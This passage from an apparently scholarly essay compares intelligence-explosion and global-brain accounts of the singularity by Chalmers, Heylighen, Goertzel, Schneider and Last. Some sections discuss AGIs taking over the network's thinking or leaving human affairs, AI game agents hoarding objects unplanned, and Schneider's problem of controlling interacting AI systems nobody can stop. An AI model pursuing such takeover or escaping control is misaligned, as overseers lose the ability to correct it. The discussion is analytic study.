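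The answer works well for embodied AI in general, but less well for AI in virtual worlds. A simulated world rich enough to teach human values would have to contain a great deal of information about human life, which Chalmers wanted to keep out. One of the maxims in his 2010 paper is "Minimize input". An AI could hardly learn human values this way and also remain strictly isolated. Chalmers also concedes in the paper that an explosion inside a virtual world may be limited, because simulating a whole physical world would take so much computing power.

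### Square roots and compilers

Heylighen's remaining objection is to self-improvement itself. He argues that when a process keeps working on its own output without new input from outside, the results tend to converge. For example, if someone enters 100 in a pocket calculator and keeps pressing the square-root key, the display shows 10, then 3.16, then 1.78, and approaches 1.

His other example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run and makes them more efficient. A compiler is itself a program, so it can work on its own code. It might double its efficiency the first time, but multiply it by only 1.3 the second time and 1.1 the third.

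In the table, the compiler's sixth entry assumes that each percentage gain after the third round is a third of the previous one. The last column adds repeated squaring, which Heylighen does not use.

| Times applied | Square root, from 100 | Compiler's efficiency | Squaring, from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 2.6 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 2.86 | 2.14 |
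| 6 | 1.07 | 3.0 | 446 |

Repeated square roots approach 1 and the compiler levels off at about three times its original efficiency, while repeated squares grow without limit. So a process that works on its own output may or may not converge. The dispute is about whether machine intelligence would level off like the first two or keep growing like the squares.

Real compilers stop improving sooner than the one in Heylighen's example. Compiling itself makes a compiler faster but doesn't change the translation rules that determine its output. After a round or two it normally produces an exact copy of itself, and developers check for this when they test a new compiler. Unlike a compiler, an intelligent designer could write better rules. The example therefore models a speed-up well but an intelligence explosion poorly, unless the designers also run out of ideas.

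Chalmers did not answer these examples directly, but he did answer a similar objection from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who argued that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the series, which requires each machine to be more intelligent than the previous one by at least a fixed amount, δ. However small δ is, enough steps of that size will exceed any limit, so the series cannot level off as the compiler does.

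This also answers Heylighen's point, but only logically, because a definition cannot guarantee that the next machine will exist. If δ is a gain of 5 per cent, the compiler falls short on its fourth attempt, so the series ends after three steps and never reaches superintelligence. Chalmers accepts that one can question whether each machine would produce a successor, and says that this depends on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on that thesis. He also placed Heylighen among four sceptics who had not really engaged with his arguments. That is rather harsh, because the square roots and the compiler challenge the proportionality thesis, even though Heylighen does not say so.

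Heylighen's examples do not refute the thesis either. To do so, they would have to show that the gains run out before superintelligence. A process that levelled off at a thousand times human intelligence would converge, as the compiler does, and still produce the singularity Chalmers describes.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. Teachers can teach other teachers, so a "superteacher" could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts this, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. He notes that a defender of the intelligence explosion can say that designing machines is different. But the two arguments have the same form, so the defender needs evidence about machines to show the difference.

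Chalmers has a fallback argument in case machine designs stop improving soon after they pass the human level. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. He suggests that such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. The calculations could plausibly be done that fast, but the project also had to build factories and separate uranium isotopes. Heylighen's insistence on interaction with the world is most convincing here, because that work takes time however fast one thinks.

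### Why Chalmers counts a believer as a sceptic

Heylighen believes in what he calls a "true technological" singularity, in which the network becomes superintelligent. Chalmers counted him as a sceptic because Chalmers's reply defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn", and sorts the commentators by whether they think this is likely. Heylighen denies that a line of isolated machines could produce such a rise, so Chalmers groups him with people who expect no singularity of any kind.

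Although Heylighen was the sceptic, he expected the singularity sooner than Chalmers, who defended the idea. Heylighen's extrapolation put it around 2040. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040.

A global brain could come closer to satisfying Chalmers's definition than his classification suggests. In a 1998 paper with the philosopher Andy Clark, Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend into the tools and surroundings they think with. In 2010 he stipulated that minds extended by technology count as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be AI+. His formal argument also applies to "cognitive systems" of any kind. If the whole network is one cognitive system, and each reorganisation of it counts as a new generation, then a network that keeps redesigning itself would be undergoing an intelligence explosion.

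One difficulty is that a network of billions of people may not be a single mind. The other is speed, which Chalmers discussed in a reply to Robin Hanson. Hanson had argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to superintelligence without any explosion. Chalmers answered that scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three hundred years, which is enough for AI+ at best. Economic and cultural development might be more powerful, but he saw little reason to expect a community's intelligence to rise within a few centuries by as much as the gap between a mouse and a human. By Hanson's estimate, the last increase of that size took 100,000 years.

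Heylighen would presumably answer that the last 100,000 years are a poor guide because friction has fallen so much since then. His hyperbola depends on that acceleration continuing. The two men therefore disagree about terminology and also about how fast a society can become more intelligent, which neither of them has measured.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In 2012 Heylighen supported his case by observing that stand-alone AI had made little progress. That claim is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which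 a computer checks every step. The next day Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof counts against the strict version of the embodiment argument, because Claude has no body and yet helped settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. Mathematics is probably the subject in which a body matters least, so a narrower claim about, say, surgery or carpentry could still reasonably be defended. But Heylighen's claim was about superhuman intelligence in general, and mathematics has long been a standard example of what very intelligent people can do.

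It is less clear that Claude was working alone. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A person and a program worked together, at least at first, and Heylighen expects that kind of combination to succeed. Lean is also open-source software, one of his standard examples of stigmergy. However, the network view gives no reason to expect the machine to outpace its human partner, as Alpöge says it did.

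Heylighen's objection about values has held up better. Claude did not have to work out that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, because generations of mathematicians had already made it famous. In March 2026 Heylighen was still writing about a "(lack of) goal-directedness in AI" on his blog, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. A machine that chose its own problems, and chose ones that mathematicians later found important, would test this objection better than a proof of a famous conjecture.

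The convergence objection also remains open, since proving a theorem is different from designing a better prover. A reader can accept everything about the Riemann proof and still expect the gains from self-improvement to shrink, like those of the compiler. For the same reason, the proof supports Chalmers's first two premises more than his third. It shows superhuman ability in one field, but for the third premise that ability must extend to designing AI and continue for many generations.

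In 2010 Chalmers thought that software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He rightly doubted that programmers would write an intelligent machine line by line, and he named machine learning as one of the more promising methods, but he was too cautious about how soon it would produce results. Both men underestimated what a program could do by the 2020s. The mistake is more serious for Heylighen because his argument relied on the lack of progress.

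### Models trained on humanity's writing

A defender of the network view may object that Claude was never a stand-alone AI, because language models learn from text that millions of people wrote. Vasilaki's *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (2025) describes them as "Collective Knowledge", a condensation of human cultural and technical output whose apparent intelligence emerges in dialogue. In Heylighen's terms, a model learns from the traces humanity left. Heylighen calls science perhaps the clearest example of stigmergic intelligence, because each theory builds on published work. A proof by a model that has learned from that work seems to continue the process.

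In one version of his definition, included in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Heylighen describes the global brain as the "distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents" that interact through the Internet. An AI model that people use online is a technological agent, so it is part of the network under this definition.

If everything online is part of the global brain, the network view is too easy to defend, because any machine's achievement counts as the network's and no result could count against Heylighen. The economist Glen Weyl takes the collective view even further in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), where he says that superintelligence is a collective system and has existed for thousands of years. Heylighen cannot go that far, because he expects the transition to happen around 2040.

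We can't reliably tell whether a mind works alone from where it got its knowledge. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years working mostly in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem. He relied on other people's mathematics, and a former student, Richard Taylor, helped him repair a gap in the proof, yet most people still regard it as essentially his. If learning from others made Wiles part of a larger mind, it would do the same for every educated person, and individual intelligence would hardly exist.

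The more useful question is whether a model can work alone after training. Suppose engineers copy it to a computer with no outside connection and give it a hard problem. If it succeeds, the thinking took place inside one machine, wherever its knowledge came from. By this test, a trained model can be a stand-alone AI in Chalmers's sense, even though it learned from Heylighen's network.

Heylighen's stronger claim is that such a machine could not keep improving on its own. That depends on whether something outside the machine can identify its errors. AlphaZero improved enormously by playing against itself because the rules of the game determined who had won. A proof checker such as Lean can provide a similar check in mathematics by rejecting any proof with a faulty step. In these fields, a small program can replace the rich environment that Heylighen thought necessary. But no program can reliably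 determine whether a new drug is safe or whether people will accept a new law, so for such questions the machine would still need experiments and people.

If Heylighen is right, isolated machines should improve fastest where they can check their own answers, and more slowly elsewhere. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the first half of that prediction. The second half would be wrong if AI systems became equally good at medicine or politics without new evidence from the world.

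Models also change the network they learned from, because people publish what the models write and later readers, both human and artificial, build on it. Heylighen asks whether people and AI systems can work together through shared traces in this way. He also borrows James Surowiecki's conditions for collective intelligence, which include diversity and independence. Copies of a single model are neither very diverse nor very independent. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. With 101 equally accurate copies of a model that all give the same answer, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

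## Goertzel and Schneider on artificial intelligence inside a global brain

AI models learn from what people publish and then add to it, so they do not fit neatly on either side of a dispute between machine and network. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for AI that can handle many kinds of problem, never accepted that people had to choose between the two. Since the 1990s he has been trying to build an AGI and predicting a global brain that it would join, a prospect that mostly delights him. The philosopher Susan Schneider also expects AI systems and people to become parts of one network, but she is mostly alarmed by the idea.

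### Goertzel's intelligent Internet

Starting in 1997, Goertzel's company, Webmind Inc., tried to write a program with general intelligence, which he defined as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. The company had 50 scientists and engineers at its peak and collapsed in late March 2001. A few weeks later, in *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel (2001) described the program and the future he expected it to bring.

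Goertzel predicted two metasystem transitions. In the first, the Internet becomes a mind. AI programs acting for websites, users, companies and governments interact so intensively that they form something halfway between a society and a single mind. In the second, people fuse with this Web mind, because their appliances, their conversations and eventually most of their ideas pass through it. Goertzel took the idea of fusion from Turchin and added the earlier transition, in which the machine mind forms.

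In Goertzel's plan for the next five years of the Internet, clusters of AI servers, each an individual mind, would "drive" the whole Net by handing out problems to home computers and supplying intelligence to the machines that ran online shops. These servers would act somewhat like managers, whereas Heylighen's network coordinates itself through the traces people leave and needs nobody in charge.

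Goertzel in effect moved Good's intelligence explosion inside the network, where it also begins with one of these AI systems. People teach the system to converse and then to program. It practises on simple programs until it is good enough to improve itself. After that, Goertzel expected it to need a few years, rather than minutes, to pass human intelligence. The global brain then becomes "not only intelligent but superintelligent" and draws its human members into the change.

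organism.earth's *creating internet intelligence* collects passages from the book that Goertzel published at the end of the same year. He ranks the coming change above tools, language and civilisation, and expects it to make humanity in its present form obsolete. He did not mean this as a warning. Reschke, reviewing *Creating Internet Intelligence* in 2005, admired the book but missed any real discussion of evolution. The gap matters, because in a population of programs that compete and merge, the ones that spread best may not be the ones that serve the whole.

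Goertzel's dates were badly wrong. He expected his program's first moderately intelligent conversations in 2002, if new funding arrived quickly, and bet that the Web mind was at most ten years away. He predicted that when it arrived, the traditional economy would die, and producers and consumers would settle prices directly with the help of AI, but the traditional economy was still in place in 2011.

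### The interview with Heylighen

That year Goertzel interviewed Heylighen for H+ Magazine, and IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) also published the interview. Both men believed in a global brain, but they disagreed about much else. Heylighen accepted the Singularity as a near-term transition to a global brain. He rejected it as the emergence of autonomous superintelligent computers or as an acceleration towards practically infinite speed. He expected an S-curve, and felt that innovation had stopped accelerating in about 2000. This fits badly with the hyperbola he had extrapolated to around 2040.

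Goertzel saw the global brain as part of Vinge's Singularity and not as an alternative to it. He expected three stages:

1. Within a few decades, perhaps sooner, somebody builds a human-level AGI on a fairly small network of computers, with the Internet as a background resource.
2. The AGI joins the global brain, changes its character and greatly increases its intelligence.
3. Some AGIs leave the global brain and human affairs behind, having used both to start their own learning and self-improvement. Others stay, and progress more slowly because people can absorb only so much change.

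Heylighen's main objection was that Goertzel valued the AGI above the "background resource", when the resource mattered more. He argued that the AGI could solve few real problems without the enormous mass of data that people had put online, and that where the program ran was only a question of hardware. He suspected that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, would also be of little use without its database. Goertzel replied that Watson merely looked things up, whereas a real AGI would use what it read in its own thinking and, like him and Heylighen, question even whether 1 + 1 = 2.

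Later language models have proved both Heylighen and Goertzel partly right. They needed a vast quantity of human writing, as Heylighen expected, but Claude could not look up the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified as correct in November 2026, because it was not on the Web. Goertzel's third stage is still in doubt, because an AGI can leave the global brain only if it no longer needs what people and their surroundings supply.

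Heylighen and Goertzel also disagreed about whether the intelligence of a network can be compared with that of a person. Heylighen thought such comparisons were hopeless because a hedgehog can solve problems that a magpie cannot, and vice versa. Goertzel cited the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as a weighted average of performance over all problems. The result then depends on the weights. If the hedgehog scores 0.8 on one problem and 0.2 on another, and the magpie scores 0.3 and 0.9, the magpie wins by 0.6 to 0.5 with equal weights. If the first problem gets four-fifths of the weight, the hedgehog wins by 0.68 to 0.42.

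Unlike either animal, a global brain has the advantage of containing the people it is compared with. If it can pass each problem to the member best able to solve it, it does at least as well as any individual on every problem, and therefore overall, however the problems are weighted. A network can therefore easily be more intelligent than any one person. The hard parts are finding the right member and solving problems that no member can solve.

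Goertzel and Heylighen also disagreed about freedom. Heylighen said that the global brain would give people as much freedom as they wanted, just as a search engine lets users scroll as far as they like down a ranked list. Goertzel suspected that a well-organised mind nudging people's unconscious would make them less free than a chaotic environment does, even if they felt no difference. He thought it might also produce people who did not want freedom. Heylighen answered that culture already shapes nearly all of our beliefs, and that a global brain could at least keep a record of its reasons. Goertzel pointed out that Google keeps its ranking formulas secret, and Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle.

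### A global brain that outgrows its people

IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013) gives the abstract of a talk in which Goertzel proposed that an AGI could be the "central conscious theater" of the global brain and give it explicit goals. The AGI might eventually act as a "global AI nanny" that helped society watch its own behaviour.

Two years later, in an essay for IEET, he went much further. He argued that in the global brain, ideas that people put into words are like "concept neurons", single brain cells that respond to one person or thing, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, while vague social trends are like more diffuse memories. He and some colleagues had discussed building a humanoid robot, and he came to see the plan as a trend becoming an idea. He expected AGIs to be better than people at turning trends into ideas, and so to gradually take over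 this work. The first highly intelligent AGI would therefore be a "mind-upload of the Global Brain". He thought it was unlikely to be an isolated machine in a secret laboratory.

In *The Consciousness Explosion* (2024), Goertzel writes that groups of humans, early AGIs and narrower programs will form a global brain, and that this network, "rather than any individual AGI software system or robot", will become superintelligent.

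| Year | What a separate AGI does | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Helps to turn the Internet into a mind, then redesigns itself | The global brain becomes superintelligent, with people as parts of it |
| 2011 | Develops on its own computers, then joins the global brain | Some AGIs stay with people and others leave |
| 2015 | Takes over the thinking that people do in the network | The global brain consists mostly of AGIs |
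| 2024 | Joins people and narrower programs in a network | The network becomes superintelligent |

In all four versions the AGI develops among people, but people do not always keep an important role. If AGIs end up doing nearly all the thinking, as in the 2015 version, the global-brain singularity is a technological singularity with a long preparation. The 2024 wording also allows this, since a network can become superintelligent while its human members contribute very little. Goertzel thinks the change would feel quite different from a takeover if people were slowly becoming machines.

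His order of events is also open to challenge. In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), part of *The End of the Beginning*, a book he co-edited, a commentator tells a defender of a benevolent global brain that the scenario is plausible but that nothing shows it is likely. Individual AGIs might become superintelligent and dominant before such a network had time to flourish.

Goertzel still discusses the global brain, as in a video listed by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) in which he talks with the writer Howard Bloom and the researcher Mihaela Ulieru. His recent work pays more attention to ownership. In the 2024 book he accuses large technology companies and some governments of pushing for "a Singularity that they control". *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes his remedy, which is to develop AI on open, decentralised networks, partly using blockchains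 (shared records that no single party keeps).

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Schneider thinks that the older advocates of a global brain, among whom she names Goertzel and Heylighen, were utopians who failed to anticipate social-media bubbles, cyberattacks and AI systems with the wrong goals. In lectures at the University of Lisbon in June 2024, she gave the idea a more explicit form. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues from four premises:

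1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the Internet.
3. People become nodes of that system by connecting to it.
4. If all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

It follows that connected people become part of a global brain.

The term "hyperintelligent" covers both superintelligence and what Schneider calls *savant systems*, which have general abilities, surpass people in some ways and fall far short in others. Her example is large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the Internet but also invent facts and flatter their users. Since such models already exist, she counts the premise about hyperintelligence as true. She adds that AI could become superintelligent without ever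 matching the human pattern of abilities, because no developer would weaken a program's best skills to make it more human. Her argument therefore requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a machine that surpasses people overall, and her global brain could arise without a technological singularity.

A system must meet five conditions to qualify as a global brain. It must be a *complex adaptive system*, one whose many parts adjust to one another and produce behaviour that nobody planned, as in an economy. It must draw on a large amount of Internet content, have many of the brain's capacities, such as attention, memory and analogy, and include nodes such as data centres, cameras and people. It must also either pursue its own goals, which makes it "autonomous", or be controlled by an organisation, which makes it "leashed".

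Schneider thinks business incentives push technology companies towards building a global brain. Google handled about 92 per cent of searches when she wrote, and it connects its search engine to its email, maps, documents and storage. A worker whose colleagues edit everything in Google Docs can hardly refuse to use it. A company needs increasingly general AI to make such services work together. States have a similar incentive to combine their cameras and sensors.

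The premise about nodes depends on feedback. A humidity detector sends data to the network and receives nothing back. Someone scrolling through social media is a "d-node", or dynamical node, because the platform tracks what holds their attention and changes what it shows them, which changes what they do next. Brain implants could strengthen this feedback, but Schneider thinks an ordinary phone is enough, so she counts this premise as true too.

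Schneider is unsure only about the premise that a global brain exists. Governments may run "shadow megasystems" that combine public and secret data, and she has no way of inspecting them. In the paper, which she finished in January 2025, she nevertheless expects the premise to be true within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But if a global brain can exist undetected, nobody could show that the forecast had failed.

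The last premise is nearly true by definition, because Schneider lists human users among the nodes. The argument is valid, but most of the dispute is about whether the system she describes should be called a brain.

The philosophers Jonathan Simon and Karina Vold commented on an early version of Schneider's paper at a meeting in Montreal in 2022. There seem to be no published replies yet, possibly because the paper went online only in January 2026, although the journal issue is dated November 2024.

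### What happens to the people who join

Being part of a larger system does not mean that one's mind expands to include it. Schneider compares the d-node with Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in Clark and Chalmers's paper on the extended mind, who uses a notebook as other people use memory. Critics reply that information in a notebook is not integrated closely enough with the brain to count as part of anyone's thinking. Schneider leans towards the critics about laptops. Implants are a better case. Clark imagined a woman called Diva who loses the ability to do division and regains it through a chip in her brain. If the chip is part of her thinking, Schneider sees no reason why a wireless device outside her head with equally rich connections could not be part of it too.

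In either case, a person may not know which global brains she is a node of, or even how many. Schneider calls this the *network identification problem*. A single app can supply data to several networks, owned by different companies and perhaps tapped by a government, so even experts could not say where one network ends and the next begins. A user who gets a belief from such a system cannot easily check whether its source is reliable.

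Members can also lose some of their independence. When cells formed animals, each cell lost much of its freedom to act, while the animal became better at processing information. Schneider borrows the word "dissolvence" for this loss and fears a gradual version in which people rely on chatbots for work, advice and company while the chatbots' owners learn how to influence them. Goertzel had raised much the same worry with Heylighen in 2011, so Schneider's charge of utopianism fits Goertzel's early essays better than his later views.

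### One mind, a market or an infrastructure

Under the test in Goertzel's 2001 article, the Internet will have become a whole when the best explanation of any part of it refers to the whole. One can explain what happens in a puddle of single-celled animals by looking at the individual cells, but it is easier to explain what a cell in a human body is doing by starting with the body.

Markets already pass this test. A baker may raise the price of bread because of a drought on another continent, and the explanation lies in the world wheat market rather than in anything peculiar to the baker. Similarly, drivers in a traffic jam brake because of the jam. Passing the test therefore does not distinguish a mind from other systems. Schneider's condition about complex adaptive systems does not either, since an economy meets it. She also relies on Chalmers's notion of *weak emergence*, in which a system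 does things one would not expect from the principles governing its parts. What one expects depends partly on the observer, so a better theory could make the emergence disappear without any change to the network.

Goertzel draws a more useful distinction between parts of a single AI program. A "mind module" does one kind of thing with one kind of input, as the brain's visual system does. A mind coordinates many modules to achieve varied goals in changing circumstances. By this standard, a market is an excellent module for turning offers into prices, but it cannot be used to prove a theorem, and an electricity grid is even narrower.

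Schneider's list of human-like capacities comes closer to describing a mind, provided that the capacities work together. A company could own a search engine, a face-recognition program and a chatbot without owning a system that combines their abilities.

The brain may combine its abilities through a *global workspace*, which broadcasts one difficult problem at a time to all its specialised parts. Heylighen's 2007 paper on accelerating evolution called the Web a global workspace too. But when Goertzel asked him about it in 2011, Heylighen saw no reason why a global brain should have such a bottleneck, because billions of people and computers can work on many problems in parallel. Goertzel answered that problems far too hard for any individual might need the whole network's attention. If Heylighen is right, a global brain could be immensely capable without closely resembling a single thinker.

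One practical sign of whether a network is a single mind is how it uses a new discovery. If a hospital in Lagos found that a common drug damages the liver, a single mind would presumably use that fact in every decision it affects. On the Internet, some doctors would hear of it within hours and others after years, and the old advice would stay online. An automatic warning system would help, but it would be infrastructure, because it carries only one kind of message. A network would have a much better claim to be one mind if it routinely used whatever it learned in one place to make decisions in others, in pursuit of goals that belonged to the whole.

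Goertzel admits that society is a long way from this. In his 2024 book he describes society as less focused than a human mind and apparently unable to reason deliberately, like a small child who has never encountered language. He also imagines "mindplexes", in which separate minds insert thoughts into one another, borrow one another's goals, and merge and separate again. There might be no definite number of minds in such a system.

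Goertzel's treatment of goals is less consistent. In 2001 he defined intelligence as achieving complex goals. In 2015 he wrote that the global brain had no strong goals and that it was wrong to analyse it as a system pursuing particular ones, but he still called it far more intelligent than any individual human. That claim requires a different definition of intelligence from the one he gave in 2001.

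Neither author has much direct evidence of a collective mind. In *I'm just another neuron in the goddamn global brain* (2020), Goertzel contrasts the way he now finds information for his research papers with his student days, when he might think about an obscure idea alone for months or years. The telegraph changed merchants' access to information in a similar way, so this contrast does little to show that a collective mind exists. In 2015 he acknowledged that nobody really knew how to measure the degree to which a global brain existed. Schneider has better evidence about business incentives and the effects of social media, but it mainly supports her premise that people are in feedback loops with AI services. Feedback loops also exist between dogs and their owners, so they are not enough to establish a collective mind.

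### Controlling a network that may not be a mind

Schneider's concern about safety does not depend on the answer. Her *megasystem control problem* arises because different companies and governments design AI systems that then interact. Each developer may test its own product carefully, but those tests cannot predict how the systems will behave together, just as studying one bird cannot explain how a flock moves. Nobody has authority over all the systems, and some of them compete.

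She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI programs played hide-and-seek and began to hoard objects from their surroundings to gain an advantage. The experiment is good evidence that competition can produce strategies the designers did not plan, but weaker evidence about the Internet, where systems have many different aims instead of one game to win. However, the game's designers could watch the entire playing field, which would be harder on the Internet.

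Bank Underground's *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Tests of individual AI agents may miss abilities that appear only when many agents interact, and gradual change is hard to spot early. The post compares the difficulty of governing such systems with the 2008 financial crisis. In that crisis, links between banks spread losses that no single bank had intended, although hardly anyone thinks the banks had formed a mind.

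Schneider's problem also counts against Goertzel's remedy. Decentralised AI would make it harder for one company or government to control the network, as Goertzel wants, but it would also leave nobody able to stop the whole network if it began to do harm, and make it even harder to say where the network ends. Central control is risky too, because the same cameras and sensors that could give early warning of a pandemic could let a government track every dissident. Schneider therefore regards even a controlled global brain as dangerous in the wrong hands.

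## Last's "global brain singularity" as a stage of evolution

Nobody has authority over all the AI systems that worry Schneider, or over the world as a whole. Cadell Last, a writer on evolution and philosophy, thinks a new level of control may be about to form at the global level. Groups of people have come together under larger systems several times before, and he expects the next system to cover the planet.

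Last developed this idea in a doctoral thesis at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, which opened in 2012 with Heylighen as its director, according to PESA Agora. The thesis later became a book, *Global Brain Singularity* (Last, 2020), in which he conceives of the global brain singularity as "a future metasystem of human civilization" with a "qualitatively higher coherence of order". A metasystem is the larger system that a metasystem transition produces. Coherence presumably means that the parts obstruct one another less. For example, two countries' fishing fleets can each follow sensible rules and still overfish the sea they share, which a more coherent order would prevent.

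In October 2025 Last summarised the book's four parts in *Technological Singularity as Idea*, an essay for a course on Philosophy Portal, the website he created. In Part I he places the present in the history of the universe and describes today's fast technology and fading traditions as a "remarkable anomaly". In Part II he looks to earlier metasystem transitions for clues about the politics and economics of a global one. In Part III he treats evolution as a process running through physics, chemistry, biology, culture and technology, and asks what it might produce next. Part IV moves from the future to the present and the people trying to understand it.

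*Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) also begins with cosmic evolution, but concludes that the technological singularity is "unlikely to be any more fundamental" than many earlier developments. A long view of history does not by itself show that the present is exceptional, so Last's case for a coming transition rests mostly on Part II.

### Three transitions and a possible fourth

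In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Last (2015) sums up a metasystem transition as A1 + A2 + A3 = B. The As are separate systems, and B is the larger system they form once a new control, X, coordinates them. He finds three such transitions in human history and suggests that a fourth may be starting.

| Organisation | Main energy source | Information medium | People in one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
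| Bands and tribes | Hunted and cooked meat | Spoken language | Typically 100–250 |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Farming | Writing | From 1,000 to 100 million |
| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing | Up to 1.5 billion |
| Global metasystem (possible) | Solar power, perhaps with nuclear fusion | The Internet | 8–12 billion |

The theory's mechanism is feedback between energy and information. Great apes live in groups of at most fifty, but language allowed early humans to cooperate in larger groups and pass on hunting skills. Meat rose from about 5 per cent of their diet to about 65 per cent. The earliest written records are mostly administrative and tax lists, which helped farming states collect and store their surplus. Printing spread the knowledge needed to exploit coal, and the wealth from coal then enabled more people to read printed works.

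Each transition also extended control over a larger area in less time. Last estimates that the hunting transition took hundreds of thousands of years, the farming transition thousands and the industrial one centuries. He expects the fourth transition to let people interact with few restrictions on travel or communication.

### How it differs from the technological singularity

Last describes a metasystem transition as a step between two levels of organisation, which a sigmoid curve approximates. In a simple version of such a curve, the level L at time t is

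L = L₀ + S / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L₀ is the old level, S is the height of the step, m is the date of its midpoint and k determines how steep it is. Change is fastest at the midpoint and slows down afterwards. If k is 0.1 per year, society goes from 10 to 90 per cent of the way up the step in about 44 years. People living through the middle of it might well think they were seeing exponential growth with no visible limit.

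In the 2025 essay, Last says some scientists and technologists see this as the mistake behind forecasts of a technological singularity. He says this concern was "front and center" when he wrote the thesis.

A sigmoid, however, has to describe a measurable quantity, such as population or energy use, and a level of organisation has no units. A series of sigmoids can also still reach infinity in a finite time. If the fourth transition took 30 years and each later one took a tenth as long as the one before, infinitely many transitions would fit into about 33 years. Last's transitions do get shorter, and he writes that existing metasystems act as platforms from which higher ones can emerge. To rule out a finite-time singularity, he would have to explain why the transitions stop, or why they stop getting shorter.

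Last also disagrees with writers such as Kurzweil about what changes, complaining that technologists reduce the event to technological trends. Earlier metasystem transitions also created political and economic systems that people beforehand could hardly have imagined. A hunter with no fixed home, for example, would have struggled to understand a land tax. If engineers built a superintelligent machine and existing states and companies used it for the same purposes as before, Vinge's condition would be met, but there would be no new metasystem. People of ordinary intelligence, however, could form one by finding a better way to govern themselves.

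Last also thinks that intelligence is too narrow a measure of what people are. His 2025 essay distinguishes it from "spirit" and from wisdom, and the final part of the thesis is about self-consciousness. His argument starts with an objection to Big History, whose authors, he says in *Symbolic Orders and the Structure of Universal Internalization*, describe the universe as if they were outside it. This does little harm in geology, because beliefs about a volcano don't affect it, but a forecast about society can change society. Last's example is Kurzweil, whose ideas about the future have encouraged people to organise and build the next generation of AI.

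This is a good reason to include people's beliefs in any theory of the singularity, but a weaker reason to include meaning in the *definition*. Vinge's superhuman intelligence could arrive whether or not anyone found life more meaningful afterwards, and one can ask what it would mean for people without making the answer part of the definition. Last's later work has moved further towards such questions. In *Self-Actualization in the Global Brain with Cadell Last of Philosophy Portal*, Michael Garfield, a podcaster who interviewed Last, reports that Last recommends "staying with the lack", or accepting that something will always be missing, as a way to keep one's agency in an automated world.

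### A name that keeps changing

Last's terms have shifted over the years. BCSSS's *Global Brain Singularity* (2018), which announced his presentation of the thesis in Vienna in September 2018, described the singularity as a metasystem *transition*, whereas the published book describes it as a *metasystem*. One can ask when a transition happens, but the questions about a metasystem are how well it works and how long it lasts.

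Last (2018) wrote in *Cosmic Evolutionary Philosophy and a Dialectical Approach to Technological Singularity* that futurists often describe the next stage of human organisation as a "global technological singularity". Few of the writers who made that term popular would describe it this way, since Good and Vinge were concerned with intelligence rather than organisation. In 2020 Last contributed the chapter *Global Brain: Foundations of a Distributed Singularity* to a volume edited by Korotayev and David LePoire.

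| Source | Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Last, 2015 | Fourth human metasystem | A level of control above the nation-state |
| BCSSS, 2018 | Global brain singularity | A transition to "a higher qualitative level of existence" |
| Last, 2018 | Global technological singularity | The next stage of human organisation, which networks of scientific and technical knowledge bring about |
| Last, 2020 | Global brain singularity | A metasystem with a more coherent order |
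| Last's chapter, 2020 | Distributed singularity | Intelligence spread across the people and devices on the Internet |
| Philosophy Portal, 2025 | "The actual singularity of our present moment" | The historical change that people are living through now |

All the entries concern the whole of civilisation rather than a single machine, but they differ over whether the singularity is an event, a system or the present. The 2025 essay is internally inconsistent. Last calls the thinking behind his thesis "related but distinct" from the usual idea of a technological singularity, but then lists the global brain as one of six dimensions of the technological singularity, alongside topics such as economics and life after biology.

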